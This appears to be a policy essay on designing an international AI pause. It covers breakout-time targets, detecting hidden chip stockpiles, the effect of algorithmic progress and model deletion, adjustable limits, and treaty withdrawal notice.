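IFP, an American think tank, notes that earlier generations of AI chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. That figure is a poor guide to how long hidden chips would last, because companies often replace working chips with better ones. If nobody made better chips, an old chip would stay valuable for as long as it worked.

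If half of the hidden chips failed every three years, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 5.5×10^27 FLOP before they all failed. That would be enough for five training runs of 10^27 FLOP, but not for one of 10^28. A stock of 10,000 could not complete even one run of 10^27. Chip failure therefore severely limits small projects if dangerous models need a lot of computation. It is much less of a limit on a project that has 500,000 chips, or one whose methods improve faster than its chips fail.

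A government could also keep most of its hidden chips in storage, use a few for experiments, and bring out the rest for the final run. That would preserve the chips and reduce the electricity use and heat that might reveal them. But it would slow research, and each experiment would provide less evidence about how a method works at full scale.

### How a secret project might be found

MIRI is optimistic that inspectors would expose a large secret project by both searching for chips and keeping track of researchers. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. MIRI guesses that if the top 500 stopped this work, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. Making sure that 500 known people are not working on a forbidden project seems feasible, though intrusive.

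Auditors could also work inside the organisations that used to do AI research. Every American nuclear power plant already has two resident government inspectors. But this part of the plan is less developed, because MIRI has not yet settled on how to define forbidden research or how to check for it. AIs that could do research by themselves would make the problem harder.

A shortage of chips would not stop all research either. MIRI cites an early study in which developers had tested about two thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s, so limits on larger clusters would have affected only about a third. But many methods still need large experiments to show whether they work at scale, and a secret project might have too few chips to test all its promising ideas this way.

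Spreading the chips over many small sites would make each site harder to find but the whole project easier to discover. MIRI built a simulator to study training over the internet, in which each site trains on a different part of the data and sends its results to the others. A frontier-scale operation would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Inspectors who found one site might trace its network traffic to the rest, although the operators could disguise that traffic.

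The number of people involved in a secret project strongly affects the chance that someone reports it. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. With 10,000 technicians, the chance of at least one report is 63%, compared with 5% for 500 people in a single guarded building. A government that can hide one large site would probably prefer it to thousands of small ones.

A secret facility is easier to hide if it is small. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

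Those results are for facilities that nobody was trying to hide. If a government concealed its site, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. They say this range is very uncertain and that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public researchers can.

As training methods improve, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller facilities. The next table assumes that a dangerous model initially needs 100,000 H100-equivalents and shows how many years pass before a smaller cluster could train it in the same time.

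| Improvement in methods | 10,000 are enough | 1,000 are enough | 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 100-fold in ten years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 10-fold in ten years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |

At the fastest rate of algorithmic progress, the hardware for a dangerous project would fit in a container before a state could rebuild the chip industry. That rate seems unlikely once most researchers have stopped and most chips are gone. But a few discoveries could have the same effect, and some commenters on *AI 2040* expect researchers to find a learning algorithm that needs only modest hardware. Others think this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If such an algorithm is found, dismantling would be much less valuable, since destroying advanced chips does little to stop a model that can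 run on ordinary ones.

Dismantling may also make the search easier. If nobody may own AI chips, any chip an inspector finds is evidence of a violation, whereas under an agreement that leaves millions in use, the inspector has to check whether it is legal. Large data centres would also be rarer, although the internet would still need some. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips reached the black market, inspectors would have to find the hidden stock only once.

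Inspectors would still have to guess how capable a hidden project had become. MIRI discusses letting an international authority run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as a secret one might have. Its progress would give inspectors some idea of what size facility to look for. The shadow project would also involve the dangerous research the agreement was meant to stop, and MIRI has not decided whether running one would be wise.

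## A proposed target of two to three years

Negotiators could start from the breakout time they want and work backwards to the limits. An essay on AI breakout time, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, proposes this for a pause between the United States and China. Governments would limit models and chip stocks so that a skilled team with ample resources, starting from what is permitted, would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous model. Here, a dangerous model is one that can improve itself without human help (full recursive self-improvement) or carry out attacks with biological weapons.

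The essay argues against freezing AI just short of danger, because a cheater might cover the remaining distance before inspectors noticed. It calls for confidence that the true breakout time is at least one year, so that slow institutions have time to react. Since any estimate will be very uncertain, it prefers aiming for three years and getting one to aiming for one year and getting four months. In both examples the estimate is three times too long. The same error would turn two years into eight months, so only the upper end of the proposed range meets the one-year standard.

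Three years is a demanding target. If a breakout required only a main training run of 10^28 FLOP, it would take three years on about 264,000 H100-equivalents. To get down to that number, the five largest American owners would have to give up 98% of the chips they held at the end of 2025, and China 76%. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, each side could keep only about 26,000 H100-equivalents. States could keep more if a breakout also required a lot of research, but negotiators would have to agree on how much research it required.

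### Trading models against chips

A pause could permit stronger models if it permitted fewer chips. As an illustration, the author suggests that allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with N chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing Fable 5.0, an earlier model from Anthropic, with 2N chips. The actual trade-off between model strength and chip count depends on what the cheater still has to do.

Suppose a state would need 24 months to break out from the weaker model and 12 from the stronger one, using the same chips. An agreement that permits the stronger model must halve the state's speed to keep the breakout time at 24 months. If only a training run of fixed size remains, removing half of the chips is enough. If the remaining work is research, the agreement must remove 63% of the chips under the fivefold rule that Forethought applied to Plan A, or 75% under Gan's square-root rule.

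In September 2026 the author believed that full recursive self-improvement was one to two years away at the current pace. If so, existing models fail the three-year target. The author's "gut instinct" was that governments should delete at least GPT-6, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, although a pause that kept GPT-6 might still work, but with less room for error.

Deletion can't move the starting point back past the best models whose weights are already public, because anyone may have a copy. The author puts those models six to eight months behind the leading private ones. If danger is 12 to 24 months from the frontier, it is 18 to 32 months from the best public models at the same pace. Deleting every stronger model might therefore give a breakout time of two years, but not three without also reducing the chips available.

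Even this probably overstates the benefit. A company that deleted its best model would still know how to train it, and if it kept the code and data, it could repeat the run. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 41 days at the largest known data centre. Governments could order companies to delete their code and datasets too, but researchers would remember a good deal.

Deleting only the newest model would help even less if the previous one is nearly as good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by only 37 days, because researchers kept working with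 the best model already in use.

Many companies train their models on the output of a rival's stronger ones, a method called distillation. Deletion would do more to slow these companies, because they could not distil a model that no longer existed. The author thinks Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation.

A public model may also be a better starting point than its score suggests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the far more capable o3 to reinforcement learning. Negotiators who judged breakout time by GPT-4o's original score would have underestimated how capable a similar base model could become with further training.

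A state with good spies can start from the best model it can steal. Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that he wants laboratories to pause work on better methods until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while American companies were still developing it. Better security would not hinder a breakout by the leader, however.

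### How different is uranium?

The author defends a longer target than Iran's partly on the grounds that AI progress accelerates, while every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work. The second 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium does take as much work as the first, but uranium takes less work to enrich further as its enrichment level rises. Starting from 60% uranium, Iran needed only about 2% of the work it would have needed under the deal's limits.

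Partly enriched uranium therefore shortens breakout as sharply as the author fears a strong permitted model would. This similarity is a reason to include existing models in any estimate, but it also means that uranium and AI differ less than the essay suggests.

AI is still different because it can speed up the research itself, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. If a stronger model halves the remaining research and doubles the speed of that research, breakout time falls to a quarter of what it was. A stock of enriched uranium that halved the remaining work would only cut breakout time in half.

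### How much AI is speeding up research

The best evidence on this effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase was probably due to AI doing research.

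Research that would have taken three years at the earlier pace would take 18 months at twice the speed, and between 12 and 28 months across METR's whole range. Uncertainty about the speedup alone could therefore turn a three-year estimate into one year, which is the size of error the author wants to guard against.

The speed-up could also grow. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A pause that left every model and chip in place could then start with a breakout time of less than a year.

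There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case AI systems doing research had little to do with the speedup.

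In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI labour has so far roughly doubled the speed of research without running short of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that research depends on chips, but he also thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. If it does, chip cuts would lengthen breakout time more than the recent evidence suggests.

Data from OpenAI's own training runs show an even larger change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, examined 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, six months brought as much improvement as three and a half years at the old one.

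gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI solved its problems, applied the research it had built up and then made use of computing power it had not been able to use for pretraining. The steep fall would not continue for long.

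This explanation would be reassuring about the pace of ordinary progress but not about breakout. A state that observed a training cap for two years would also build up untested ideas and unused computing power. If gw is right, OpenAI has shown how quickly a developer can catch up once it can train large models again.

The loss data are only one measure. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indexes of capability show no matching break, and METR hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Negotiators would need those measurements to tell whether a permitted model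 was one year or three years from danger.

### Better methods with the same chips

Breakout time can shrink during a pause even if the permitted models and chips stay the same. Suppose a state's chips would need six years to train a dangerous model, and better methods halve the FLOP required every year. After one year, the same training run would take three years, and after two it would take 18 months. The table also shows the effect of a threefold annual improvement, which is the recent average rate for AI, and the share of its chips a state could keep if the run still had to take six years.

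| Years into the pause | Run if FLOP needed halves each year | Chips a state could keep | Run if FLOP needed falls threefold each year | Chips a state could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 years | 100% | 6 years | 100% |
| 1 | 3 years | 50% | 2 years | 33% |
| 2 | 18 months | 25% | 8 months | 11% |
| 3 | 9 months | 13% | 2.7 months | 4% |
| 5 | 2.3 months | 3% | 9 days | 0.4% |

Six years overstates the breakout time even on the first day, because a cheater would finish sooner by waiting for better methods than by starting immediately. If the FLOP needed halves each year, a cheater could wait two years, train for 18 months, and finish after three and a half years. If the FLOP needed falls to a third each year, the best plan takes about 2.6 years. A run that would take three years on the first day gives a breakout time of only 2.5 years at the slower rate of improvement and 2 years at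 the faster one. An estimate based on the length of a single run should therefore include the option of waiting.

A pause would probably slow the discovery of better methods, but chip limits alone may not slow it much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation behind 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made about half of them with no more than eight H100s, or with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine took negligible computation, though testing them could require many chips at once.

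If half the improvements had produced half the progress, the threefold annual gain would have been about 1.7-fold under such a cap. The run in the table would then halve about every 15 months. This is a rough guide, because some improvements matter far more than others. Barnett also counted only experiments that developers reported, which leaves out failures and later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably learn to use them more efficiently.

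The limits could become more effective with time. The FLOP used for a typical improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP on roughly 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow research. Barnett concludes that governments would also need legal restrictions, and MIRI's draft treaty accordingly bans some research.

A ban that covered only model design would miss the efficiency gains that come from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In small training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, so the FLOP needed halved roughly every 13 months.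 Under such a ban, companies could go on collecting and filtering data for legal models, and a cheater could use the results.

Some improvements don't show up in such small runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers under a strict cap might overlook it. A state that broke out and trained at large scale could suddenly benefit from several such methods, so its breakout time could be shorter than tests within the cap suggested.

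### Limits that can tighten

The two-to-three-year proposal would therefore let the authority in charge of the pause lower its limits. In one example, the strongest permitted model is Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7. If someone leaks a method that makes AI 20% more efficient, the authority should strongly consider ordering companies to delete Model 8 and go back to Model 7. If someone publishes a model above the permitted level, nobody can recall it, so the authority should reduce the number of chips each owner may hold.

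These rules respond only to what the authority knows about. A secret project is unlikely to report its discoveries, so its breakout time would shrink while the official estimate stayed the same. An honest company might also keep quiet if it could lose its best model by announcing a better method. One remedy would be to reduce the chip allowance by an agreed percentage every year, unless a review found that methods had improved more slowly. Owners could plan for such a schedule, but if it halved the allowance every year, they would have only 3% of their chips left after five years.

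Most proposals for adjustable limits, including OpenAI's, are about loosening them. Under Finke's proposal, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising a cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Requiring everyone's consent to loosen a limit is sensible because one worried government can prevent a mistake, but the same rule is dangerous for tightening a limit because a government that benefits from a leaked method could block the response. An agreement could let the authority tighten limits immediately and require the parties' consent to reverse the change. But few governments would want an international body to have that much power over their largest companies.

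### How long is long enough

The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary, but supports it by noting that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. A better basis for a target is the total time needed for detection, decision and enforcement, the last two of which make up the response time. The figures below are assumptions, and the last column multiplies the total by three to allow for the error the author fears.

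| Type of breakout | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Total | Target with a threefold allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with declared chips | Days | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Secret, with declared chips | 2 months | 2 months | 3 months | 7 months | 21 months |
| Secret, with hidden chips | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 21 months | 63 months |

On these assumptions, a target of two years would be enough for both kinds of breakout with declared chips, but even three years would be too short for a hidden cluster if the estimate of its breakout time was three times too long. A single target for all cases would be wasteful, because a hidden cluster has far fewer chips and may already need much longer than a declared site. A better approach would be to calculate breakout time separately for each type and compare it with the matching total.

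The decision to act may take the longest. Nearly six years passed between the inspectors' first findings against Iran and the bombing of its enrichment plants. Governments had other options during those years and hoped some would work, so the delay does not show how fast they could have acted. Still, if governments took a third as long to act on an AI violation, a two-year target would leave no margin.

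Preparing a decision in advance could be much easier than lengthening breakout. Under the square-root rule, an agreement would have to remove 56% of a state's chips to stretch two years of research to three. Shortening the response by a year would add just as much to the margin. Governments could agree beforehand on what counts as proof and what each of them will do. But promises to punish a great power are hard to believe, whereas removing chips directly limits what a state can do.

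Instead of stopping the project, the other side could restart its own development. The target should then be compared with a catch-up window such as Gan's, where a pause in the main example needed just under seven months. A three-year target would be more than enough on paper, but it would also slow the restart if both sides had given up their chips.

### Notice before leaving

A lawful withdrawal gives other states a different kind of warning. Finke based the recommended four months' notice on the record time for building a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and started building a data centre, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it.

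Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. START required six months' notice, its successor New START required three months, and the Paris climate agreement required one year. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, required two years.

The four months are a notice period, while Iran's one year is a breakout time. Notice runs from a government's announcement until it may lawfully exceed the limits. Breakout time runs from its decision to break out until it has a dangerous model or, in Iran's case, enough uranium for a bomb. If a state obeys the limits throughout its notice period and then needs a year to break out, other states have 16 months of warning. If it needs only one month, they have five months, four of them from the notice. A state that cheats may give no notice, so negotiators should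 not count those four months towards a breakout target.

A long breakout time could make a short notice period acceptable. With three years between withdrawal and danger, four extra months of notice matter little. A government may also be more willing to sign if it can leave quickly. Finke considers being able to leave important because governments' views on AI may change faster than their views on most other policy.

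But a long breakout time also defeats the purpose of Finke's withdrawal clause. If a country outside the agreement could finish its data centre in four months, a member that needed three years to rebuild its capacity could not stay ahead by withdrawing. The two-to-three-year target therefore works best if every country able to obtain enough chips has joined, or if members can stop the others from obtaining them. Finke would leave out the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.
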